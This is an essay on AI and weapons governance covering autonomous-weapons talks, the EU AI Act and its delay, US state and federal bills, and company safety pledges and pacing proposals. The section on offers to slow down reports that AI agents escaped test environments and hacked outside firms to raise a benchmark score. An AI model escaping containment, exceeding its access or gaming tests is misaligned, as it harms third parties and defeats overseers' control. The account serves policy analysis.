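Lists of successful bans are subject to selection bias because the cases people study differ systematically from those they leave out. Governments are more likely to sign a treaty when it requires them to give up little. Historians can then easily study the signed treaty because it has a text, a date and a list of members, while a proposal that officials dropped after one meeting leaves few records.

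Suppose governments discuss early bans on 40 weapons. Nobody much wants 10 of them, and governments ban all 10 successfully. At least one major power wants each of the other 30. Governments sign bans on only three of those, and one ban holds. Someone who studied only the signed treaties would find that 11 of 13 bans held, a success rate of 85%. But the success rate is 28% for all 40 weapons and 3% for the 30 that a major power wants. If AI belongs with those 30, the 85% rate doesn't show how likely an early ban on it is to succeed.

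This bias makes it more striking that Emery-Xu and colleagues found no clear precedent even among treaties that governments signed. But few military technologies have been as important as nuclear weapons, so governments have had few chances to set a precedent. If each attempt had a one in four chance of success, ten attempts would still all fail about 6% of the time. Failures such as the Baruch Plan are reason for caution, but they are too few to show that success is impossible.

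Hindsight can also make a ban seem less important than it was. If a ban stops armies from building a weapon, they never learn to rely on it, and people later conclude that nobody wanted it. Looking at what governments said and bought before the ban helps avoid this mistake. The British analysts' low opinion of biological weapons supports the view that governments gave up little by banning them. The American and Chinese laser programmes suggest that some demand existed and that the protocol stopped it from growing.

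### Autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention, provide a test that does not depend on hindsight. Governments began discussing them in 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty that includes the laser protocol. Few armies had such weapons then, apart from defensive systems such as guns that shoot down incoming missiles. The talks should have had a good chance if starting early were enough.

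By December 2021, after eight years of talks on autonomous weapons, delegates could barely agree to meet for ten more days the following year. Trager thought a ban was harder to achieve here than for biological and chemical weapons because powerful countries expected autonomous weapons to become useful. Such weapons may eventually strike precisely while keeping their operators out of danger. Some states are also unlikely to accept the inspections that a reliable ban would need.

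In October 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on states "to conclude by 2026 a legally binding instrument" on autonomous weapons, according to the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots. Most governments supported the general idea. The UN General Assembly passed the resolution *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions. The resolution called on the Geneva group to finish the elements of an agreement with a view to future negotiations, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, which describes the earlier committee vote.

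General Assembly resolutions, even those passed by large majorities, do not bind the countries most likely to build the weapons. One of those countries, the United States, was also becoming less willing to discuss limits. It voted for a separate resolution on military AI in 2024 but against a similar one in 2025, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The country changed presidents between the two votes, so the reversal is weak evidence that growing military interest hardened its position.

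The Geneva group agreed on a text in September 2026, according to Arab News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Magnus Løvold, writing for a publication of the advocacy group Lex International, considers it heavily watered down. The main decision came at a review conference in November, where Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By the middle of the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States preferred voluntary rules, and Russia argued that existing law was enough. The convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so either country could block the proposal.

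*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text changed over the last two days. By Thursday evening, delegates had added "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate". On Friday the binding protocol became a "framework protocol", which nobody could quite define, and later an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. At about two on Saturday morning, the draft still proposed to negotiate an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Guterres had asked for exactly those in a message to the conference, according to *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026). Russia reportedly objected to "prohibitions and restrictions" and to "negotiate", and both had been removed by half past three.

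Under the final wording, a group of experts will "elaborate" an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and governments will then decide whether it should be binding. Switzerland, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called this a "significant step forward", while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate a treaty. The goal Guterres set in 2023 is out of reach. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) describes his 2026 deadline as one for launching negotiations, which is an easier goal, but the conference missed that too.

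As in Rubinstein's bargaining model, the more patient side had the advantage that night. Most delegations wanted a result before they went home. Russia could accept having none, so it had little reason to compromise, and the majority made one concession after another.

The twelve years of talks fit the rival explanation better than the hopeful one. Major powers resisted a binding treaty before the weapons were widely available, presumably because they expected to want them. As the talks continue, states are also coming to depend on the weapons, which is the second obstacle. Activists say that armed drones have already chosen and struck targets on their own in a few conflicts, although ABC News reports that armies have not yet deployed such drones widely. A ban would also be hard to verify, because a software update can make some remotely piloted drones autonomous.

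Supporters of a treaty could avoid the consensus rule by negotiating elsewhere, as governments did for the bans on landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined neither ban. A similar treaty could still stigmatise the weapons and bind the countries that sign it, but it would not restrain the armies most likely to use them.

Trager suggests two narrower agreements that the major powers might accept. They could keep the most advanced autonomous weapons for themselves and offer security guarantees to countries that forgo them, or they could ban simpler versions that many countries and armed groups could otherwise acquire. Either agreement would protect the advantage of the powers that have to enforce it. The ban would be most useful if agreed before cheap autonomous drones spread, since collecting weapons and erasing know-how is much harder than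 stopping people from acquiring them.

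## Laws passed before other governments act

Russia and the United States could block a treaty on autonomous weapons because the talks needed their consent. A legislature can regulate its own market without other countries' consent, and its law can still change what companies sell abroad and what other legislatures pass. A country that cuts its own pollution can weaken its bargaining position, but a market rule also binds foreign companies that want to sell there.

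### How one market's rules spread

The legal scholar Anu Bradford uses the term "Brussels effect" for the influence of European Union rules outside the EU. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) describes two forms. In the *de facto* form, companies follow EU rules in countries that don't require them to. In the *de jure* form, other governments write similar rules into their own law.

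A company facing a new EU rule has to decide whether to stay in the EU and, if it stays, whether to sell the compliant product everywhere. Suppose it earns 100 outside the EU with its original product. The compliant version would earn 97 there, because some customers like it less, and would cost 1 more to run, leaving 96. If maintaining a separate version for the rest of the world costs 6, selling two products leaves only 94, so the company applies the EU's rule worldwide. If the separate version costs only 2, selling two products leaves 98, so the company follows the rule only in the EU.

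Bradford gives five conditions for the effect. Most of them have more to do with the market or the product than with the date of the law.

| Condition | Why it matters | Does being early help? |
|---|---|---|
| A large market | Companies lose too much by leaving | No |
| The capacity to write and enforce good rules | Companies comply when rules are workable and fines are likely | Little, and an early regulator may understand the technology less well |
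| Stricter rules than elsewhere | A product that meets the strictest rule can usually be sold anywhere | Yes, while few other countries have rules |
| Customers and suppliers who stay put | The market does not shrink when the rule raises costs | No |
| Separate versions that cost more than a single one | Companies prefer to sell one product everywhere | Somewhat, because companies have already paid to meet the early rule |

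Siegmann and Anderljung give two reasons why going first helps. Other governments are less likely to write incompatible rules if a model law already exists. If a government writes incompatible rules anyway, companies have already paid the fixed costs of complying with the EU's rules and may keep following them elsewhere. Even a published draft can have some of this influence. But a small country that legislates first can influence other governments only by giving them a text to copy, since foreign companies can ignore its market.

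### The General Data Protection Regulation

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, is the usual example of the Brussels effect. It gives people rights over the data organisations hold about them and applies to any organisation that offers goods or services to European residents, wherever the organisation is based. Fines can reach 4% of a company's annual turnover.

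Companies extended some of these rights to people elsewhere. Siegmann and Anderljung cite a 2019 study in which 58% of popular websites let American users both delete their data and take it to another service. They also count six countries that had adopted similar rules by 2022, including Japan, Argentina and New Zealand. California passed a similar law, and China's 2021 law gives citizens comparable protection against companies, though not against the state.

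It is hard to say how much the GDPR contributed to the spread of data privacy laws. The legal scholar Graham Greenleaf counted 120 countries with such laws in 2017, the year before the GDPR took effect, and 162 in early 2023. Most of these countries had therefore legislated before the GDPR took effect, although some later revised their laws to match it.

Europe had data protection laws before the EU adopted its own. The German state of Hesse passed one in 1970, and Sweden passed a national law in 1973. The Council of Europe opened a treaty on the subject, Convention 108, in 1981, and the EU's first directive followed in 1995. Some scholars credit the convention, rather than the directive, with spreading these ideas. Hesse and Sweden supplied a model, but their markets were too small to change how companies behaved worldwide. The EU's market was large enough, and the EU acted before the United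 States had a general privacy law that could compete with its own.

The GDPR was expensive for companies. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) compared European and American customers of a large cloud-computing provider. After the law took effect, European firms stored 26% less data and did 15% less processing than comparable American firms, as if data had become 20% more expensive. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) found that the law drove about a third of the apps out of Google's app store and that the number of new apps fell by half.

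The law was partly intended to reduce the use of personal data, so these figures don't reflect only harm. But some of the gains went to companies the law was supposed to restrain. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg found in *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023) that websites used 15% fewer outside technology suppliers for European visitors in the week after the law took effect, and that Google and Facebook gained share among those that remained. The overall change had faded by the end of 2018.

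Enforcement started slowly. Regulators issued about 91 fines in the first year and had issued 990 by the end of 2021. Ireland's regulator oversees many of the largest American companies, and a 2021 report by the Irish Council for Civil Liberties found that 98% of the major cases referred to it were unresolved. Counting similar laws therefore overstates the EU's influence if the countries that copied the text do not enforce it. For example, more than a dozen countries copied the EU's 1985 law on defective products, but that law produced little litigation even in Europe.

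### The AI Act and its delay

In 2019, Ursula von der Leyen and Angela Merkel called for a GDPR for AI. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the final text appeared in July 2024. The Act bans a few uses of AI and sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" uses, such as hiring or grading students. The Commission's draft had no chapter on general-purpose models, the kind that power chatbots, so the Parliament and member governments added one.

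The requirements were to take effect in stages, but in 2026 the EU postponed some of them through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI.

| Rules | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on certain uses | February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses such as hiring and education | August 2026 | December 2027 |
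| High-risk AI in products with their own safety laws, such as toys | August 2027 | August 2028 |

The Omnibus kept everything already in force and added two new bans, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the changes. The new bans took effect on 2 December 2026.

A lack of technical standards was one of the main reasons for the delay. A company that follows an official EU standard can presume that it complies with the law. Without one, it has to work out for itself what a phrase like "human oversight" requires. The Commission asked two European standards bodies for the high-risk standards in May 2023. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service keeps up to date, the bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one standard by October 2026. Member states were also having trouble setting up the authorities that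 would enforce the law.

Politicians also presented the delay as a way to reduce burdens on business and protect European competitiveness. The Commission had originally estimated that the law would add 6–10% to the cost of developing a high-risk system, and a study it commissioned put the figure as high as 17%. Raposo (2026) thinks the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Omnibus postponed these demands without fixing them.

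The change took effect on 27 July, only six days before the first high-risk requirements would have applied. Legislators had hoped for a deal in late April, but disagreements over the list of regulated products held it up, according to Mondaq's legal briefing *Digital Omnibus on AI*. Parliament voted on 16 June, and the member governments made their decision on 29 June (Official Journal of the European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026).

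Companies that had prepared for the EU's August 2026 deadline spent money sooner than they needed to. Those that had counted on a delay were right, so more companies may do the same next time. The delay also weakens one of the advantages of going first, since companies that have not yet paid to meet the EU's rules have less reason to apply them elsewhere.

The duties for general-purpose models are the part of the law that matters most for frontier AI, and they have applied since August 2025. Developers must document their models, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Those with the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. Enforcement began in August 2026. The EU has no official standards for these duties either, so the Commission points developers to a voluntary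 Code of Practice. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, but Meta refused.

### How the 2022 forecast has held up

Siegmann and Anderljung expected both forms of the Brussels effect for parts of the AI Act. They thought the *de facto* form was most likely where large American companies sold high-risk systems, such as medical devices and software for managing workers. They expected requirements for risk management and record-keeping to spread further than the bans, which mostly concern governments or remove products from the market.

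The forecast about high-risk systems remains largely untested, because the requirements will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Companies may have changed some products in advance, but they have not yet had to decide whether to sell one version or two.

Other governments' laws give the forecast mixed support. South Korea passed an AI law in December 2024 that imposes special duties on "high-impact" systems, a category much like the EU's "high-risk" one. The law took effect in January 2026, so South Korea is applying such rules before the EU. Japan's 2025 law relies mainly on voluntary cooperation. Siegmann and Anderljung also expected the EU to remain stricter than the United States, and it has. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares frontier AI rules up to June 2026, finds that EU rules cover more models, risks and kinds of harm than any American state law.

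They were most perceptive about how EU rules might influence US federal law. They doubted that Congress would copy the EU directly, but thought that states might adopt similar rules and that companies would then lobby for a national version. California and New York now require developers to publish a safety framework, assess catastrophic risks and explain how they reduce them, as the EU's Code of Practice does. CSIS says that sponsors of a possible federal law are drawing on the same requirements.

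This resemblance does not prove that the EU caused the American laws. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, before the AI Act took effect, leading AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks. CSIS describes governments and companies as influencing one another. American legislators could have taken the idea from the companies, just as countries with privacy laws could have taken theirs from Convention 108.

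The cost of making separate versions also depends on what an AI rule covers. An article in the Yale Journal on Regulation argues that developers cannot afford to train a different frontier model for each state, because a second model would be a billion-dollar undertaking. A rule about training is therefore likely to affect everyone who uses the model. Switching off a feature in one country costs much less, so rules about use should spread less. Disclosure rules spread almost automatically, since anyone in the world can read a safety framework that a company publishes to satisfy California.

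### State laws and the fight in Congress

California has unusual influence because many AI companies have their headquarters there and its market is large. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, told the magazine Reason that any comprehensive AI law passed in California would probably become the national standard in practice.

California's first attempt failed in September 2024, when Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed S.B. 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down. A year later he signed a lighter law, S.B. 53, which relies mainly on disclosure. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December. The act gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident. Illinois has since passed a similar law that also requires outside audits, which California and New York had considered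 and dropped. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends these laws' shared emphasis on disclosure, arguing that the technology changes too fast for detailed rules.

Supporters of a single national standard want pre-emption, which means that federal law overrides state law. Their proposals have become steadily less ambitious.

| Date | Proposal | Effect on state AI laws | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
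| Mid-2025 | Moratorium in a budget bill | Stops states enforcing most of them for ten years | Senate rejected it in July 2025 |
| Late 2025 | Addition to the annual defence bill | Overrides laws specific to AI | Congress left it out |
| June 2026 | Draft of the Great American AI Act | Overrides some for three years | Sponsors rewrote it |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act | Overrides new ones on subjects such as audits and incident reports | Sponsors revised it |
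| December 2026 | Revised FRONTIER Act, MONITOR Act and SAFE AI Act | Leaves stronger ones in place | Congress has passed none of them |

The moratorium was unusually broad. LawAI, a legal research institute, contrasts it with the 1978 airline deregulation law, which overrode state laws only on fares, routes and services. The moratorium would have applied to almost any state law aimed at AI models or automated decisions, without replacing those laws with federal rules.

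State laws can improve the terms of a federal deal by changing what each side gets without one. Suppose a national law is worth 10 in total to AI companies and supporters of regulation. With no state laws, the companies' fallback is 5 and the supporters' is 1, so Nash's bargaining solution gives them 7 and 3. If state laws reduce the companies' fallback to 3 and raise the supporters' to 3, each side gets 5. The companies now need Congress to replace differing state rules, and the supporters can refuse a weak federal law.

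The best evidence for this comes from the summer of 2026. On 4 June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft bill that would have pre-empted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Pre-emption drew heavy criticism, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. The sponsors spent seven weeks narrowing it, then introduced the FRONTIER Act. The bill would have required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). It would also have required independent audits, as Illinois does.

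But the state frontier laws cannot explain why pre-emption failed the first time, because the Senate rejected the moratorium before either governor had signed a bill. Some Republicans opposed pre-emption on principle. Reason (2025) names three House members who considered it federal overreach, along with Senator Marsha Blackburn, who had helped defeat the moratorium. Events outside Congress also mattered. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own, and CSIS says this made the Trump administration much more concerned about frontier AI. Democrats then won control of Congress in the November elections. Each of these factors would have weakened the case for overriding state laws even if California had done nothing.

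The administration has also opposed state laws without waiting for Congress. An executive order in December 2025 created a task force to challenge them in court and threatened to withhold some federal funds. In Utah, a frontier AI bill by the Republican Doug Fiefia died in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia then ran for the state Senate and defeated a sitting senator. Presidential pressure probably works better on states governed by the president's own party, which would make California and New York harder to stop.

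Three frontier AI bills were before Congress in early December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release. The revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, and Obernolte has not formally joined it. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

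None of the bills is close to becoming law. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven AI bills had passed committee by mid-September, but none had reached the House floor. The state laws stay in force while Congress fails to agree, so delay favours the states for now, though a future Congress could still override their laws.

### When to switch from regional to global rules

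If early laws in a few places make wider rules easier to agree on, governments have to decide when to attempt them. Karatayev, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2020) use a simulation to study this question in *A well-timed switch from local to global agreements accelerates climate change mitigation*.

The model divides the world into regions, each containing several players, such as countries. Each player either pays to cut emissions or does nothing. Once a majority of the players in a region are cutting, they can penalise the rest, at some cost to themselves. Suppose cutting costs 1, imposing penalties costs 0.5 and the penalty is 2. Without penalties, a player loses 1 by cutting and nothing by refusing. With penalties, it loses 1.5 by cutting and helping to penalise others, and 2 by refusing, so it cuts.

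The first majority is hard to get. Players usually copy whichever strategy does better, but one occasionally switches by chance, as a country might after a natural disaster. A small group is much more likely to reach a majority this way. If each player has a 20% chance of cutting at a given moment, the chance that at least three out of five are cutting is about 6%. With ten regions of five players each, there is a 45% chance that at least one region has a majority. The chance of a majority among all fifty players at once is about one in two million.

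In the simulations, starting with a global agreement always fails. Regional agreements succeed eventually, but slowly, because each region has to wait for cooperation to start there by chance. The best results come from starting regionally and switching to a global agreement once enough players are cutting to penalise the regions that have not joined. This halves the time for 80% of countries to commit. The switch can work before half the regions have joined, and it is especially useful when regions are economic rivals, because some of them never act under regional agreements alone.

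Switching from regional to global penalties too early can delay progress for a long time, because players stop imposing regional penalties before they have enough support for global ones and end up with neither. The 2025 moratorium would have had a similar effect in the United States by suspending state laws before Congress had agreed on a national one. Bills that leave stronger state laws in place avoid this danger. Karatayev and colleagues also find that trying both levels at once does little harm if players lose little when an attempt fails, but that players should concentrate on their own region first if they lose a lot.

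The model fits American states better than it fits the world. Its regions are all the same size, but two countries dominate frontier AI, so most governments could adopt compatible rules without covering the most important developers. The EU can influence American companies through its market, but Siegmann and Anderljung expected it to have less influence over Chinese companies, which mostly sold at home or already made separate products for export. Governments deciding when to seek a global agreement should therefore consider how much of the world's frontier development existing rules cover, rather than how many countries have passed them. By that measure, California's law matters more than the laws of dozens of countries with no frontier developers.

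## Company commitments made before the stakes rise

California and New York now require developers to publish safety frameworks, but several companies had written such frameworks before any law required them. A company can bind itself without waiting for a legislature or a foreign government, so its promise can come years before a statute or a treaty, though it is also easier to withdraw than either.

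### What a company gains by promising early

A company can use an early commitment to shape later law. Legislators writing rules for an unfamiliar technology often borrow from what the industry already does, and a company whose own practice becomes the rule has already paid to comply. Companies also write proposals for legislators. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) points out that OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal AI law in June 2026, the day after a White House executive order on AI and in the same week that its chief executive, Sam Altman, met congressional leaders.

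Promises also help with recruitment. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes asking new employees who chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice, and that customers sometimes have a similar effect. Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top", but concedes that it works best for a company in the lead and that leading also speeds up the whole field.

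This is a chief executive's account of his own company's influence, but the dates fit it. Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar documents in December 2023 and May 2024. The British government had also asked companies for their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, so Anthropic's example was not the only pressure on them.

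An early promise, like a Windfall Clause, costs a company little because the company may never have to honor it. Suppose a company promises to halt for six months if one of its models proves dangerous. Halting would cost it 2 units, and breaking the promise would cost it 10 in lost staff and customers, so people can believe the promise. If the business then grows tenfold while the penalty stays at 10, halting costs 20, and the company loses less by breaking the promise. The promise stays credible only if the penalty grows too. The company can also avoid much of the penalty by rewriting the promise before it has to halt.

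### The Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, setting out which risks it would consider intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risks below that level.

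METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, counted twelve companies with published frameworks during 2025, or three-fifths of the signatories. They included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, so the frameworks covered a larger share of frontier development than of signatories. Some of the twelve were late. Elon Musk's xAI published a draft in February 2025, promised a final version within three months, and released it in August.

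Publishing a document is easier than keeping the promises in it. Each company chose its own thresholds, and nobody could penalise a company that ignored them. Anthropic welcomed the commitments before the Paris summit but said governments needed to enforce the transparency of the plans. The companies also began to make their safeguards depend on what their rivals did. In April 2025 OpenAI gave itself the option of relaxing its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones.

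### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

In its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised that if its models became more capable than its safety measures could handle, it would pause training until the measures caught up, except in an extreme emergency. In February 2026, it replaced this with its current, weaker promise to delay, which applies only while it has a significant lead.

Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *Time* that month that stopping would not have helped anyone while competitors raced ahead. The company argued in its new policy that if careful developers paused and others did not, the least careful would set the pace. This argument has some merit. Scher and colleagues thought that a halt by the entire United States might gain only about six months, and a halt by one company would gain less. A rigid promise can also distort a company's judgement, because staff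 who know that a test result would stop the business have a reason to doubt the test.

Chris Painter of METR warned in the same article that without firm triggers, danger could rise gradually without setting off an alarm. The criticism grew harsher in November, when the Center for AI Safety organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the signatories accuse Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cite the February decision.

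Anthropic could have made the same argument in 2023, when it also had competitors who might not stop. By 2026, it had more to lose by stopping. A pledge that a company withdraws once it has too much to lose will not restrain it when restraint matters most. The old promise may still have achieved something by giving other companies, and later legislators, a model to copy. That influence survives the change of policy, but the next promise of this kind will be harder to believe.

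### Offers to slow down together

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman said the breach forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). More than 1,100 employees of frontier companies then signed a letter about pacing AI development. The letter, quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, says each company is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". The employees wanted the US government to help develop tools for slowing AI development across the whole frontier, and did not ask any company to slow down first. Experts told Fortune (2026) that no single company could credibly do so.

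Amodei took up the idea in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he writes that two things had convinced him: AI was increasingly building its own successors, and a more capable version of the swarm that attacked Hugging Face might take over much of the internet within 6–12 months. He proposes three steps:

1. Frontier companies give outside evaluators access like that of an employee.
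2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to only one of the three steps, the one that does not slow it down. The other two depend on rivals and governments, and Amodei says some coordination between companies would need government support for legal reasons. He also says coordinated pacing need not sacrifice "commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI".

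In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks why the industry should be trusted to set its own pace, and observes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public. A leader has more to gain than its rivals from a rule that slows everyone equally, because it keeps its lead. But Altman and Musk responded favourably, which is hard to explain if the proposal helped only Anthropic.

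Even the unilateral step had limits in practice. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, examined how much AI was speeding up research inside the company. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the details could help other developers go faster. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions mean outsiders have to take METR's word for much of the assessment. METR could at least disclose that evidence had been redacted, which a company's own report need not do.

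Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that on 29 September six companies signed an accord at the White House that called for internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord is voluntary, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to give it legal force, so the companies may have been helping to write a later rule.

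OpenAI made its offer in November, when its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits that developers would promise not to cross until people could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. The limits would rest partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain about the next word, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. Lower perplexity means better prediction. Researchers call the logarithm of perplexity loss.

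On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, expanded on this in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which presents limits on superintelligence as part of keeping people in control. They say they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender that control, and that every frontier company should be willing to promise the same. In 2023, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever wrote that stopping superintelligence would be risky and difficult, and might fail even with global surveillance.

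Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI does not say in its new offer where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. OpenAI argues that the rules must be shared so that careful companies are not left behind. It says it paused work on its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from a training environment, and that the pause came "at a real competitive cost". A company can therefore pause on its own, but OpenAI also decided for itself when to resume.

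Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He publishes Anthropic's own loss figures, offers to work on shared measures, and lists three drawbacks of limiting loss. The most important is that loss reflects only the first stage of training, in which a model learns from text. It misses reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of overall capability. The Chinese report *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (凤凰网科技, 2026) adds, from Kaplan's data, that GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, so the limit would have stopped the weaker model first.

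Kaplan's other objections are that companies could easily game the measure and that a limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which may carry greater risks of misbehaviour. A company has an interest in which measure its rivals adopt, but outsiders largely agree with Kaplan's objections. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that a model that never used the letter Z would have infinite perplexity and could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick but might miss subtler ones.

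Larsen and colleagues also worry that companies would keep discovering better training methods and save them up, so that whoever broke the limit, or waited for it to rise, could advance very quickly. They would therefore restrict progress in methods too. They still favour the proposal because even a flawed standard would buy time, and companies could improve it later.

By early December the two companies had published comparable data but had not agreed on a limit. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to match it within about two weeks, a small example of Amodei's race to the top. Neither company gave up much by disclosing, but both would give up far more by limiting training, and each has made its acceptance of limits conditional on the others.

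### When promises work and when companies want rules

Making a promise depend on others can be a weakness, because it gives every company an excuse. It can also be what makes the promise work. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, model two teams racing for a large prize. A team that skips safety precautions works 1.5 times as fast, but may suffer a disaster that wipes out its winnings. If the risk of disaster is 50%, their illustrative values give these average payoffs per round:

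- 51 each if both teams are careful.
- 39 each if both cut corners.
- 76 for a team that cuts corners while the other is careful, and about 1 for the careful one.

When the risk is between 33% and 78%, each team does better by cutting corners whatever the other does, although both would prefer to be careful together. At a lower risk, both teams gain from speed. At 20%, for example, each gets 62 if both cut corners and 51 if both are careful. A regulator that punished all risk-taking would make them worse off in such cases, and early in a technology's development the regulator may not know how high the risk is.

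Han and colleagues instead let teams promise each other, before the race, to be careful. The promise takes effect only if both teams make it, and a team that refuses faces no penalty. At a 50% risk, a team that refuses now gets a payoff of 39 rather than 76, because the other team cuts corners too. A team that joins and keeps its promise gets 51. A team could still promise and then cheat to get 76, so a sanction has to reduce the cheater's payoff to below 51.

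In the model, the sanction slows both the cheat and the team that imposes it. If the cheat's speed falls from 1.5 to 0.5 and the other team's falls by 0.3 to 0.7, the other team wins. An outside institution can impose the sanction instead. Han and colleagues find that in a short race, promises backed by either kind of sanction lead to good outcomes at every level of risk.

The offers made in 2026 include the conditions but not the sanctions. Voluntary agreements are also likely to work less well for frontier AI than in the model, where a disaster harms only the team that caused it. When an accident would harm the public, letting a team stay outside the agreement is much more dangerous. And with three or more companies, one refusal could release all the others from their commitments.

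Companies may also ask a government to bind them. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) studies a developer that builds a general-purpose model and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use, such as medicine. The developer invests in safety first, then the specialist adds more, and they share the revenue. Suppose, for simplicity, that each unit of safety in the final product brings in 4, which the two split equally, and that each pays the square of the number of units it adds.

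| Rule | Units the developer adds | Units in the final product | Developer's payoff | Specialist's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Final product must have 1.6 | 0 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 0.64 |
| Developer must add 2, final product must have 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Under the weak rule, the developer can do nothing and leave the specialist to meet the minimum, so the product ends up less safe than with no rule at all. Laufer and colleagues call this backfiring. (They let the two bargain over the revenue in advance, which the table leaves out, and find the effect across a wide range of settings.)

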